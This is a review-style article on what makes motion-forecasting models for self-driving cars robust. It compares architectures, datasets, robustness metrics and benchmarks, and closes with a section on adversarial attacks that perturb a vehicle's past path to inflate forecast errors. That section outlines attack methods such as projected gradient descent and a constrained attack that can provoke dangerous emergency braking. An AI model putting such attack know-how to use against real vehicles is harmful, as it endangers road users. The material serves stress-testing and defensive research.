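# Architecture and Training Data as Sources of Robustness in Motion Forecasting for Self-Driving Vehicles

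## The forecasting task and the competing explanations of robustness

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction, is the task of predicting where the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving vehicle needs these forecasts because it has to choose its own path before it can see what everyone else will do. Most current research uses neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. These networks become less accurate when sensor data is wrong or when the streets differ from those in the recordings. Some lose much more accuracy than others, and those that lose little are called robust.

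Researchers disagree about where robustness comes from. Some credit the model's architecture, while others credit the amount of training data, its variety, or its similarity to the test conditions. If architecture matters most, a developer would redesign the network; if the amount of data does, they would send out more cars to record it. The dispute is still open because most published comparisons change two or three of these factors at once.

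### From past tracks to possible futures

In most self-driving systems, perception software turns camera and lidar readings into a list of road users and their positions, a motion-forecasting model (the predictor) forecasts their movement, and a planner then picks the vehicle's path. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie et al., 2025) points out that benchmarks usually test the predictor on its own, using clean tracks that no real perception system delivers.

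Every modern model takes much the same input. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) lists the recent states of the road user in question and its neighbours, the layout of the road, and traffic signals such as lights and speed limits. A state is a position, usually with speed and heading. The length of the past varies between datasets. In Argoverse 2, a public dataset built from the logs of a self-driving fleet (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), the model receives five seconds of movement at ten readings a second and must forecast the next six seconds. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, it receives one second and must forecast eight. Moving a model from one dataset to the other therefore changes the task as well as the streets, unless researchers first trim both to the same lengths of past and future.

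A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight, and its past track is often consistent with both. The predictor therefore outputs several paths, usually six, each with a probability. For each path, many models predict a two-dimensional probability distribution over the car's position at each future time step, and the centres of these distributions form the path.

How a car uses these predicted paths depends on its planner. Bouzidi and colleagues tested several predictors with two planners in a simulator, on 50 interactive scenes of 15 seconds each. One planner uses only the most probable path. It collided in 12% of the scenes even with perfect forecasts, so forecast errors did not cause those collisions. The other planner keeps a fallback ready for several of the predicted paths. It collided in 2% of scenes (one scene) with perfect forecasts and in 2% to 8% (one to four scenes) with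 the learned predictors. With this planner, driving did not get much worse until the average forecast error reached about 1.3 metres. A difference of a few centimetres on a leaderboard therefore probably doesn't matter to passengers, but an error that jumps by metres does, and robustness research looks for such jumps.

### Three ways to measure the error

Let $y_t$ be the true position at future step $t$, with $T$ steps in all, and let $\hat{y}^k_t$ be the position at that step on the $k$-th of $K$ predicted paths, which has probability $p_k$. The two common errors are

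$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}^k_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_k \lVert \hat{y}^k_T - y_T \rVert .$$

The first is the average distance to the truth along the best path, the second the distance at the end point alone. Neither looks at the probabilities. The third metric does, and Feng, Bahari and colleagues, in *UniTraj*, a framework that puts several datasets and models into one format, use it as their main score:

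$$\text{brier-minFDE}_K = \text{minFDE}_K + (1 - p_{k^*})^2 ,$$

where $k^*$ is the path that ends closest to the truth.

For example, a car drives straight on at 10 metres a second, and a predictor offers three paths for the next three seconds, with one position per second. Path A, with probability 0.7, has the car braking and misses by 1, 3 and 6 metres. Path B, with probability 0.2, drifts sideways and misses by 1, 2 and 3 metres. Path C, with probability 0.1, has the car speed ahead and then slow down, and misses by 3, 4 and 2 metres. The average errors are 3.33, 2 and 3 metres, so minADE, the smallest average error, is 2 metres, from path B. The smallest final error, minFDE, is also 2 metres, but from path C. Brier-minFDE is 2 + (1 − 0.1)² = 2.81. It would be 2.09 if the predictor had given path C a probability of 0.7.

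A planner that uses only the most probable path would have acted on path A, which ends 6 metres off. The best-of-$K$ metrics hide this error because they reward a model for having the right answer anywhere on its list. The Brier penalty corrects for that only in part, since it can never exceed 1, but it is still large relative to current errors. The entry that won the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge had a minFDE of 1.36 metres and a brier-minFDE of 1.92, so the penalty made up almost a third of its score.

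Degradation is the rise in one of these errors when conditions worsen. Some researchers report it in metres and others as a percentage of the original error, and the same models can rank differently under the two measures.

### Damaged inputs and unfamiliar streets

*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways conditions can worsen. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input of a recorded scene. A distribution shift is a difference between the sources of the training and test data, without any deliberate change to the data.

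Heading errors are a realistic perturbation because they occur in real driving. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023) reports larger heading errors on the road than expected, and reproduces an extreme case by turning the last observed heading of each target by 90 degrees. Many predictors first rotate the whole scene so that the target faces a fixed direction, so this one error turns the map and all the neighbours sideways. The minADE of MultiPath++, a strong model of its time, rose from 1.34 to 20.7 metres. A rule that only extends the current velocity stayed at 8.83 metres because it never uses the heading. Deleting the map raised the minADE of MultiPath++ only to 2.30 metres. Adversarial perturbations are harsher, because an algorithm searches for the small change, often well under a metre, that makes the error as large as possible.

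To test predictors under distribution shift, *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses a dataset whose test set includes cities (Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv) and weather (rain, sleet and snow) absent from the training set. All of its tracks are real. A predictor may have to forecast, for example, how drivers slow down in sleet when its training data contained no sleet.

Perturbations and distribution shifts sometimes overlap, because a perturbation can push a scene outside the training distribution. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark every road user that influenced the recording vehicle in scenes from the Waymo dataset, then perturbed the scenes by deleting all the others. On average, only 13% of road users were marked, so the deletion leaves a nearly empty street, and the team suspects that models fail partly because such streets are rare in training. *ControlledShifts*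 (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) deliberately combines the two by reserving the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users for testing and deleting those road users there.

More varied training recordings can help against distribution shift by including the missing conditions, but it is harder to see why they would help against an adversarial perturbation, which no recording contains.

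### The datasets and what counts as their size

Four datasets recur in this literature. Three were recorded from instrumented cars, and the fourth, rounD, was recorded by drones over German roundabouts. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), a benchmarking framework, uses rounD to test whether models trained mostly on American streets transfer. The table gives three measures of dataset size. The last comes from *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026), which converted 24 datasets to one format.

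| Dataset | Place | Recorded from | Scenarios, per Wilson and colleagues | Training trajectories, per Feng and colleagues | Size, per Westny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | Cars | 250,000 | 180,000 | 249,880 |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | Cars | 104,000 | 1,800,000 | 576,012 |
| nuScenes | One US city and Singapore | Cars | 41,000 | 32,000 | 195,103 |
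| rounD | Germany | Drone | – | – | 111,973 |

Argoverse 2 has more than twice as many scenarios as Waymo but only a tenth as many training trajectories. Waymo's 104,000 scenarios are 20-second recordings, which the benchmark cuts into overlapping windows, and one window can supply several vehicles to learn from. The nuScenes scenarios must also overlap heavily, because 41,000 separate eight-second scenarios would fill about 91 hours and the whole dataset holds 5.5 hours of driving. A claim that "more data" made a model robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the data is measured in scenarios, trajectories or hours.

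There is no agreed measure of a dataset's variety either. Wilson and colleagues count cities and kilometres of distinct road, and Argoverse 2 covers 2,220 km to Waymo's 1,750 km. They also selected scenes after recording, using a score that favours unusual movement, complicated maps and crowded surroundings. Feng and colleagues instead look at the manoeuvres in the data and at how far a simple extrapolation of the past track falls from the true future path. Waymo is more varied on those measures.

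### One name, several models

Most of the models in the next table are transformers, networks whose layers compute how much each element of the input matters to each other element. Several, including AutoBot, SceneTransformer, ADAPT and FJMP, can forecast all road users together rather than one at a time. *ADAPT* (Aydemir, Akan and Güney, 2023) does this with a final layer whose weights adjust to each road user, while *FJMP* (2022) first builds a graph of who influences whom. The counts for SceneTransformer include the one in its original publication, *Scene Transformer* (2021).

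| Model | Design | Parameters, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | Light transformer encoder and decoder | 1.5 (Feng and colleagues, Bouzidi and colleagues, Navarro and colleagues) |
| Wayformer | Transformer that merges all inputs early | 15.1 (Navarro and colleagues); 15.2 (Bouzidi and colleagues); 16.5 (Feng and colleagues); 42 (Roelofs and colleagues) |
| MTR | Transformer that guesses a goal, then refines the path | 27.2 (Navarro and colleagues); 60.1 (Feng and colleagues); 65.2 (Bouzidi and colleagues) |
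| SceneTransformer | Attention over time and over road users in turn, in one global frame | 7.6 (Navarro and colleagues); 15.3 (*Scene Transformer*) |
| MultiPath++ | Recurrent network, scene centred on the target | 125 (Roelofs and colleagues) |
| ADAPT | Joint forecast, end point first | – |
| FJMP | Joint forecast along an influence graph | – |
| QCNet | Transformer that encodes each scene element in its own frame | – |
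| Forecast-MAE | Transformer that first learns to fill in hidden parts of scenes | – |

Studies can use the same model name for different networks. *Wayformer* (2022) describes a family of models with one, two or four layers of 64, 128 or 256 units. Its code was not public, so Feng and colleagues wrote their own version. Studies that disagree about whether Wayformer is robust may well have tested different networks. Navarro and colleagues also shrank MTR from 60 million parameters because they lacked the computing power for the full model.

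Differences in training further complicate comparisons between architectures. Forecast-MAE is distinguished mainly by its pretraining, in which it reconstructs hidden tracks and lanes, and *Forecast-PEFT* (2024) applies the same pretraining to Wayformer. An advantage of Forecast-MAE over another model could therefore come from pretraining rather than architecture. Schumann and colleagues compare ADAPT and FJMP with AutoBot and Wayformer without listing parameter counts, so model capacity is also uncontrolled.

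### What each explanation claims

The architecture explanation holds that robustness comes from the model's structure. It includes several claims, which could be true or false independently. One concerns how the model represents movement. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (2024) compares QCNet and Forecast-MAE with a model that uses smooth polynomial curves, on the idea that such curves cannot reproduce the measurement quirks of one dataset. Another claim concerns what the model attends to. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that forecasting all road users jointly draws attention to those who do not matter.

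Researchers disagree about whether more capacity makes a model more or less robust. Feng and colleagues think that larger models gain more from extra data because they have more room to absorb it. Bouzidi and colleagues, who cut MTR's parameters by 86%, suspect that the larger versions overfit, learning incidental details of the training recordings.

The dataset-size explanation also usually relies on overfitting. A model trained on few examples can learn a coincidental pattern, such as a link between the number of parked cars in a distant lot and a vehicle's path. With more examples, the coincidence averages out. This explanation concerns only the number of examples, with their mix held constant.

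According to the diversity explanation, robustness depends less on the number of recordings than on the range of places, speeds and manoeuvres they cover. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with two American cities. Motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit, and no quantity of Detroit recordings makes up for that difference.

Westny and colleagues give the most explicit version of the resemblance explanation. They train one network to place scenes from all 24 datasets in a shared space, measure how far apart the datasets lie, and claim that this distance predicts how well a model will transfer from one dataset to another. The distance from a broad dataset to a narrow one can be short while the reverse distance is long, because the broad dataset already contains scenes like those in the narrow one.

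These explanations predict different results when different models are trained on the same data. If architecture determines robustness, some models should degrade more than others, and their ranking should stay the same when they are retrained on another dataset. If only the training data matter, the models should degrade by similar amounts, even if their ordinary accuracy differs widely.

Suppose instead that the model is fixed and the training data grow. If robustness depends on the amount of data, degradation should fall with every addition of ordinary driving, even from streets already in the training data. If it depends on diversity, more driving on those streets should help little, while new cities or manoeuvres should help a lot. If it depends on resemblance to the test conditions, only data close to those conditions should help, and distant data may do nothing or even harm robustness.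 If it depends on architecture, degradation may still fall as data are added, but a gap between models should remain at every amount of data. If architecture matters because of capacity, a model as small as AutoBot should also stop improving while a large one continues.

The explanations differ most when the number of training examples stays constant and the mix changes. The size explanation predicts no effect. The diversity explanation predicts that models trained on the broadest mix degrade least on every test set. The resemblance explanation predicts that the best mix depends on the test set, so training on a few thousand examples from German roundabouts could give better results on rounD than training on a much broader American collection, but worse results in Phoenix. The pure architecture explanation predicts that changing the mix does not change the models' ranking.

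Real cases rarely fit only one explanation. MultiPath++ failed when given the wrong heading because its design rotates the scene. Yet when the same team retrained it on the original scenes together with copies that had the wrong heading, its error under that fault fell from 20.7 to 1.31 metres, with no change to the architecture. The training data compensated for a weakness in the architecture, but only for a fault the team had anticipated.

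Swapping whole datasets also changes several factors at once. Argoverse 2 and rounD differ in size, variety, country, road type and recording instrument, and rounD resembles a rounD test set more than any American dataset can. Schumann and colleagues credit both the size and diversity of the training set and the architecture, but they compare exactly these two datasets, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of size, diversity and resemblance to the test data.

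## How robustness is scored, and how the score changes the ranking

Before researchers can explain why one predictor is more robust than another, they have to establish which one is, and that depends on how they score robustness. They measure how much the error grows, either in metres (absolute degradation) or as a percentage (relative degradation), and often also compare the error after the disturbance. Here are three invented predictors.

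| Predictor | Ordinary error | Error after the disturbance | Absolute degradation | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 m | 0.90 m | 0.40 m | 80% |
| B | 0.80 m | 1.10 m | 0.30 m | 38% |
| C | 2.00 m | 2.50 m | 0.50 m | 25% |

A is the most accurate after the disturbance, B's error grows by the fewest metres, and C's error grows by the smallest percentage. A developer could truthfully advertise any of them as the most robust. A planner would do best with A, because it has to act on the forecast it receives. C is the least accurate model in the table before and after the disturbance, and its percentage is low only because its error was so large to begin with.

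Measuring degradation in metres can also make a weak model look robust. A predictor that ignores its input and always forecasts a car driving straight ahead at 30 miles an hour would show zero degradation under every perturbation, because corrupting the input cannot change its forecast.

Real comparisons have the same problem. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained two versions of QCNet on Waymo and tested them on Argoverse 2. The first learned only from the road user that the benchmark scores, and the second also learned from the rest of the traffic in each scene. On Argoverse 2, minADE was 0.349 metres (88.4%) higher for the first version and 0.351 metres (102.0%) higher for the second. They interpret this as worse robustness for the second version. But the two increases differ by only 2 millimetres, and the percentages differ because the extra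 training had already cut the error on Waymo from about 0.39 to 0.34 metres. The second version is still more accurate on Argoverse 2, with an error of about 0.70 metres against 0.74.

Accuracy without a distribution shift cannot replace any of these scores. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a small polynomial predictor that differ in how they learn from the surrounding traffic. On Argoverse 2, where both were trained, the first version has the lower final error for its most probable path, at 2.555 metres against 2.830. On Waymo, the second has the lower error, at 2.938 metres against 3.453. The second version also has the smaller absolute and relative degradation, so the choice of score does not change the ranking under shift here.

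### When improvements cancel failures

All three numbers are computed from an average over many scenes, which can hide large changes in individual forecasts. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted irrelevant road users from Waymo scenes, their MultiPath++ model got worse on average, but its minADE improved in 43.0% of the examples. If one forecast improves by half a metre and another worsens by half a metre, the average change is zero, even though the deletion should not have changed either forecast.

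Roelofs and colleagues therefore take the size of the change in each example, drop its sign, and only then average:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \text{minADE}^{\text{perturbed}}_i - \text{minADE}^{\text{original}}_i \right| .$$

The two ways of averaging can rank the same model very differently. For a version of SceneTransformer that forecasts all road users jointly, average minADE rose by 0.011 metres after the deletion, the smallest rise of the six models the team tested, but its Abs(Δ) was 0.170 metres, the second largest.

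Abs(Δ) still compares each forecast with the one path the driver took. If the driver went straight, a model could swap a left turn for a U-turn among its six paths and show no change. The team therefore also compares the two sets of predicted paths directly. They draw both sets on a grid of half-metre squares and divide the number of squares that both sets touch by the number that either touches. A result of 1 means both sets touch the same squares. The measure ignores speeds and probabilities, so a forecast of a car braking in its lane can match one of the same car driving on if both touch the same squares.

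This is closer to the usual definition of robustness. Hagenus and colleagues define it as consistent output when the input changes slightly, with no mention of error. But a model can be consistent by ignoring other traffic. On a related measure, the distance between the two closest paths from the original and perturbed sets, Wayformer's forecasts changed least when irrelevant road users were removed (1.4 centimetres). They also changed least when relevant ones were removed (1.6 centimetres), although a good predictor should often change its forecast in that case.

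### ControlledShifts

*ControlledShifts*, an August 2026 benchmark by Navarro and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt so far to score robustness in motion forecasting. A weak model can look robust because its performance has little room to get worse, so the benchmark reports one score for accuracy and another for how little performance changes when the data shift.

The benchmark uses about 45,000 Waymo scenarios and records nothing new. Each version of it measures one property of every scenario, then puts scenarios at one extreme of that property into the test set (15%) and divides the rest between training (70%) and validation (15%). The team calls the training and validation scenarios *seen* and the test scenarios *unseen*. Three properties give three splits:

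- **Background road users.** The unseen scenarios are the most crowded ones, minus their irrelevant road users.
- **Safety relevance.** A scoring rule rates how much danger the surrounding traffic poses to the recording vehicle, and the highest-rated 15% are unseen.
- **Road layout.** The team turns each map into a graph, computes a numerical fingerprint of its shape, and groups similar fingerprints. The unseen scenarios come from the most distinct groups, which are mostly long straight corridors with few crossings.

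A fourth, uniform split divides the scenarios at random and provides a reference without any shift.

The team trained AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR once on each split. They also trained a naive baseline with 0.6 million parameters that receives only the recording vehicle's past track, with no map or other traffic. The scores use five error measures: minADE, minFDE, brier-minFDE, the miss rate (the share of scenes in which no predicted path comes close enough to the truth) and the collision rate (the share in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's true path).

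For error measure $m$, model $p$, reference $r$ and split $b$, the basic quantity is a ratio of errors,

$$\rho^{(m,p,r)}_{b,\text{seen}} = \frac{m^{(r,b)}_{\text{seen}}}{m^{(p,b)}_{\text{seen}}}, \qquad \rho^{(m,p,r)}_{b,\text{unseen}} = \frac{m^{(r,b)}_{\text{unseen}}}{m^{(p,b)}_{\text{unseen}}} ,$$

which is above 1 when the model has a lower error than the reference. The score on one split is the geometric mean of the two ratios, averaged over the set $\mathcal{M}$ of five measures, and the final score $R$ is the average over the three shifted splits:

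$$r_b^{(p,r)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \sqrt{\rho^{(m,p,r)}_{b,\text{seen}} \cdot \rho^{(m,p,r)}_{b,\text{unseen}}}, \qquad R^{(p,r)} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b} r_b^{(p,r)} .$$

The *quality* score takes the naive baseline as the reference. The *stability* score takes the same model's own result on the uniform split.

Wayformer's quality score on the background split is 3.10, the average of its scores on five measures. For minFDE, the naive baseline scores 11.36 metres on the seen scenarios and Wayformer scores 2.43, a ratio of 4.7. The ratio on the unseen scenarios is 4.3, and the geometric mean of the two ratios is 4.5. The same calculation for the collision rate gives only 0.66, because Wayformer's paths come too close to other road users more often than the baseline's do.

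The next table gives both final scores and, for each shifted split, how much minFDE rises from the seen to the unseen scenarios.

| Model | Parameters, in millions | Quality | Stability | Rise, background split | Rise, safety split | Rise, road-layout split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 15.1 | 2.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 m (21%) | 0.24 m (11%) | 0.22 m (8%) |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 2.28 | 0.84 | 0.72 m (27%) | 0.59 m (21%) | 0.93 m (37%) |
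| MTR | 27.2 | 2.24 | 0.99 | 0.69 m (21%) | 0.34 m (11%) | 0.25 m (8%) |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 1.03 m (23%) | 0.31 m (8%) | 0.68 m (17%) |
| Naive baseline | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.39 m (12%) | 0.33 m (3%) | −0.37 m (−5%) |

The two rankings are nearly reversed. The naive baseline comes last on quality and first on stability, while Wayformer and AutoBot lead on quality and finish at the bottom on stability. On the background split, real models show the same pattern as the invented example above. The baseline's error rises the least in percentage terms but the most in metres, and Wayformer has the lowest error after the shift.

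On that split, the baseline's error rises by 12%, although the baseline never sees other road users and so cannot be affected by deleting them. The rise must come from the scenarios themselves, which are the most crowded and presumably harder to forecast whether or not the other road users are deleted. Some of the 21% to 27% rise in the four transformers probably has the same cause, but the benchmark does not separate it from the effect of the deletion.

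Ranking the models by collision rate gives yet another order. AutoBot has the lowest rate on every split, although its minFDE degrades the most. The other three transformers have higher rates than the baseline on most splits. Navarro and colleagues conclude that the larger models mostly improve the geometry of their best path, and that these gains do not carry over to safety. On the safety split, the average minFDE rises by 11% but the average collision rate rises by 26%, so scoring that split on distance alone would underestimate its difficulty.

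The stability ranking is especially open to doubt because the stability score, despite its name, doesn't measure the drop from seen to unseen scenarios. Wayformer scores 1.03 on the safety split, which should mean that it lost nothing, but its minFDE is 11% higher on the unseen scenarios. Removing the most dangerous scenes from the seen set made it easier than the uniform one, and this offset the harder unseen set in the geometric mean.

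The baseline's first place depends on a single split. Its stability is 0.95 on the background and safety splits and 1.19 on road layout, where the unseen scenes are mostly straight roads that suit a model whose only input is the past track. Its average over the other two splits ranks fourth of five. Ranking by each model's worst split would put MTR first. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which covers time-series forecasting in general, compares a ranking by average degradation with one by the worst scenario. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), on driving systems that steer from camera images, reports robustness separately for each number and combination of changed conditions.

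Even the 1.19 is suspicious. The baseline's minFDE is about 10.6 metres on the uniform split, but on the road-layout split it is more than two metres lower, at 8.0 metres on the seen scenarios and 7.7 on the unseen ones. Both splits divide the same 45,000 scenarios, and moving the easy roads into the test set should, if anything, have made the remaining ones slightly harder. Most likely, one training run went better than the other. Navarro and colleagues write that they trained every model once per split, "so all reported differences are attributable to the induced shift". With only one run per split, the differences can't be attributed to the shift, because they could also come from random variation between runs.

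The benchmark holds the source of the recordings, the format and the forecasting task fixed, but it cannot show which feature of a model produces stability. Among the four transformers, stability rises roughly with size, from 0.84 for AutoBot to 0.99 for MTR, but the models also differ in structure, and the smallest model in the benchmark is the most stable. Every score also depends on the reference used, and Navarro and colleagues say they know of no ideal one. A constant-velocity rule is easy to interpret but so inaccurate that it compresses the differences between real models, while a learned baseline separates the models more but is harder to interpret.

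### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Researchers in image classification faced the same confusion between accuracy and robustness, and they addressed it by comparing each model with others of equal accuracy on the ordinary test set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test set and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate after the shift, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

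To compare them, the team plots many ordinary models by their accuracy on the standard test set and on the shifted one. For ImageNet, the photo collection that long served as the field's main benchmark, 78 such models lie close to a straight line once both axes are on a log-odds scale. The line gives an expected shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ for any standard accuracy $x$. A model's *effective robustness* is its distance above the line,

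$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big) .$$

Suppose the line predicts 68% accuracy under distribution shift for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 79% for one with 90%. If the models actually score 75% and 76% under the shift, the first has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −3.

Effective robustness alone can mislead, because a change might lift a model above the line while making it less accurate on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute *relative robustness*, the gain in shifted accuracy over the same model without the change. On a test of small differences between video frames, models trained on adversarial images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness, so they were less accurate under the shift than the models they started from.

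Among 204 image models, differences in architecture added little robustness beyond what standard accuracy predicted. Only training on larger and more diverse data improved robustness on several natural distribution shifts, and it did not always help. One network trained on 300 million images was slightly less robust than its standard accuracy predicted.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 models and to tasks such as sorting satellite images. Across 219 models, the line explains 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a second ImageNet test set. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it, even with only 1% of the data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) treats it as established that, under such shifts, changing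 the size of a training set without changing its mix does not change effective robustness.

If motion predictors behaved like image classifiers, more recordings of the same streets would lower a predictor's error in a new city, and its degradation might well shrink too. But the predictor would be no more robust than any other with the same ordinary accuracy. New streets or a better architecture would count as a separate source of robustness only if they made the predictor perform better in the new city than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

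The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift doesn't always hold. When Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital, models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can even reverse the slope, so that the models with the best ordinary accuracy do worst under shift. Driving data has both, since the tracks contain measurement noise and most of the road users in a scene are irrelevant.

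The score has another limitation when models are trained on different datasets. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photos from Flickr. Each group appeared more robust when ordinary accuracy was measured on the other group's data, where its own accuracy was low. Shi and colleagues replace the line with a plane that predicts accuracy under shift from ordinary accuracy on both datasets. In a similar comparison between ImageNet and a smaller image dataset, CIFAR-10, this reduced the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models on one shifted test set from 3.9 points to 0.6. A comparison between a predictor trained on Argoverse 2 and one trained on rounD would also need to account for ordinary accuracy on both datasets.

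No published study appears to have applied effective robustness to motion forecasting. The closest approach is to choose models with similar ordinary accuracy, as Yao and colleagues tried to do, but their models match only partly. When trained on Waymo, QCNet and one of their polynomial models have almost the same average error for the most probable path (0.820 and 0.821 metres), but when trained on Argoverse 2, the polynomial model's error is 29% higher.

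Fitting a line for predictors would be straightforward. Errors in metres have no upper limit, so a logarithmic scale would replace the log-odds one, and effective robustness would be the error that the line predicts minus the error that the model makes. The five models on the background split of ControlledShifts show what the calculation looks like. A straight line through the logarithms of their minFDE values gives

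$$\text{expected unseen error} \approx 1.32 \times (\text{seen error})^{0.94} .$$

Because the exponent is below 1, the line predicts a smaller percentage rise for a less accurate model. All five models lie within 3% of the line. Wayformer does best, with an error about 3% lower than predicted, and AutoBot and SceneTransformer do worst, with errors about 2.5% higher. The baseline's low relative degradation barely sets it apart once its accuracy is taken into account. Five models are far too few to trust this ranking, and the baseline is so much less accurate than the rest that it largely determines the slope. A proper fit needs dozens of predictors at many levels of accuracy, which is presumably why nobody has made one.

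### Noise between training runs

Differences of 3% may also be partly due to chance. Training starts from random parameter values and presents the examples in random order, so two runs of the same model produce different networks, whose errors can differ.

Schumann and colleagues measured the effect on four models. They pooled the training and test scenarios of Argoverse 2 and divided them at random into nine equal parts. They trained each model nine times, with a new random start and a different part held back for testing each time (nine-fold cross-validation). AutoBot's results varied widely on every metric, while Wayformer's stayed close together. FJMP scored better than Wayformer at joint forecasts on the official test set, but over the nine runs it was sometimes better and sometimes worse.

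Schumann and colleagues attribute the spread in AutoBot's results to its structure and training as well as to the choice of test scenes, because the same kind of random division was used for all four models and Wayformer's results barely changed. Their design varies the random start and the data together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

The ranking may also change with the input sampling rate, which most comparisons treat as a detail. On the official test set, with 4.5 seconds of past movement sampled four times a second, ADAPT has the lowest minADE of the four models, at 0.730 metres against Wayformer's 0.826. At two samples a second, Wayformer stays at 0.826 but ADAPT rises to 0.882, which puts it behind Wayformer. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the change could be due to either the sampling rate or random variation between training runs.

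AutoBot also has the lowest stability in ControlledShifts. It had the largest percentage rise in minFDE on all three shifted splits, each time with a newly trained network, so its low score is less likely to be bad luck from a wide spread between runs. The gaps between MTR, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, which all score between 0.95 and 0.99 on stability, aren't supported by similar consistency, and a second set of training runs could easily reorder the three models.

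Degradation is probably noisier than the errors it is computed from, because it is the difference between two measurements and the one under shift can vary far more. In the tumour study, models still differed widely at the new hospital after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each. Schumann and colleagues ran their nine-fold test only on ordinary Argoverse 2 scenes, so the corresponding spread for predictors under attack or in a new country remains unmeasured.

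## Adversarial attacks on complete models

An adversarial attack on a motion predictor takes a recorded traffic scene and changes only the past path of one vehicle, usually the one whose future the model has to forecast. In a real attack, a hostile driver would follow the changed path near a self-driving car. Most researchers use these attacks as a stress test to find out how badly a model can fail on paths that look almost ordinary.

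Let $X$ be the recorded past path, $Y$ the true future, $f$ the predictor and $\delta$ the change to the path. The attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in C} \; \text{error}\big(f(X+\delta),\, Y\big),$$

where $C$ is the set of allowed changes. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which starts from no change and repeats two steps. It works out which tiny shift of each point would raise the error fastest and moves $\delta$ that way. If $\delta$ has now left $C$, it moves $\delta$ back to the nearest allowed change. This requires access to the model's internals, so researchers call it a white-box attack. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, as in the recent *DTP-Attack* (2026).

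If $C$ only limits how far each point may move, the search can produce a path that no car could drive.

### The first attacks, in 2022

In 2022, Zhang, Hu and colleagues published what they describe as the first attack on driving predictors constrained by real-world limits, in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average, and moved no point on the car's path by more than 1 metre. A car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre to spare on each side, so the attacked car stays in its lane.

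In one scene, a car drives straight ahead alongside the self-driving car. The attack moved the other car's path by at most half a metre, and the model then forecast that the car would change lanes. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the self-driving car would then brake at 12 metres per second squared, harder than a normal emergency stop.

The team attacked three predictors on three datasets, using 100 scenes from each dataset. FQA is a recurrent network that receives only positions, GRIP++ also receives headings, and Trajectron++ adds a model of how vehicles move and, when available, a map. The table gives the average error in metres before and after the attack, with the increase in brackets.

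| Model | Apolloscape (city) | NGSIM (motorway) | nuScenes (city) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 (+3.27) | 5.44 → 7.05 (+1.61) | 5.28 → 7.83 (+2.55) |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 (+5.17) | 7.29 → 9.24 (+1.95) | 5.46 → 8.32 (+2.86) |
| Trajectron++, no map | 1.31 → 7.11 (+5.80) | 2.31 → 9.64 (+7.33) | 5.31 → 8.73 (+3.42) |
| Trajectron++, with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 (+4.12) |

Among the three models without a map, FQA's error rises least and Trajectron++'s most on every dataset, a stable ranking that the architecture explanation predicts. Ordinary accuracy cannot explain the ranking on nuScenes, where the three models' errors start within 0.2 metres of each other, although the gaps there are small for a test of 100 scenes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FQA holds up because it relies mostly on the last two positions, so changes to the earlier ones have little effect. Trajectron++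 uses features from the whole path, which gives an attack more input to exploit.

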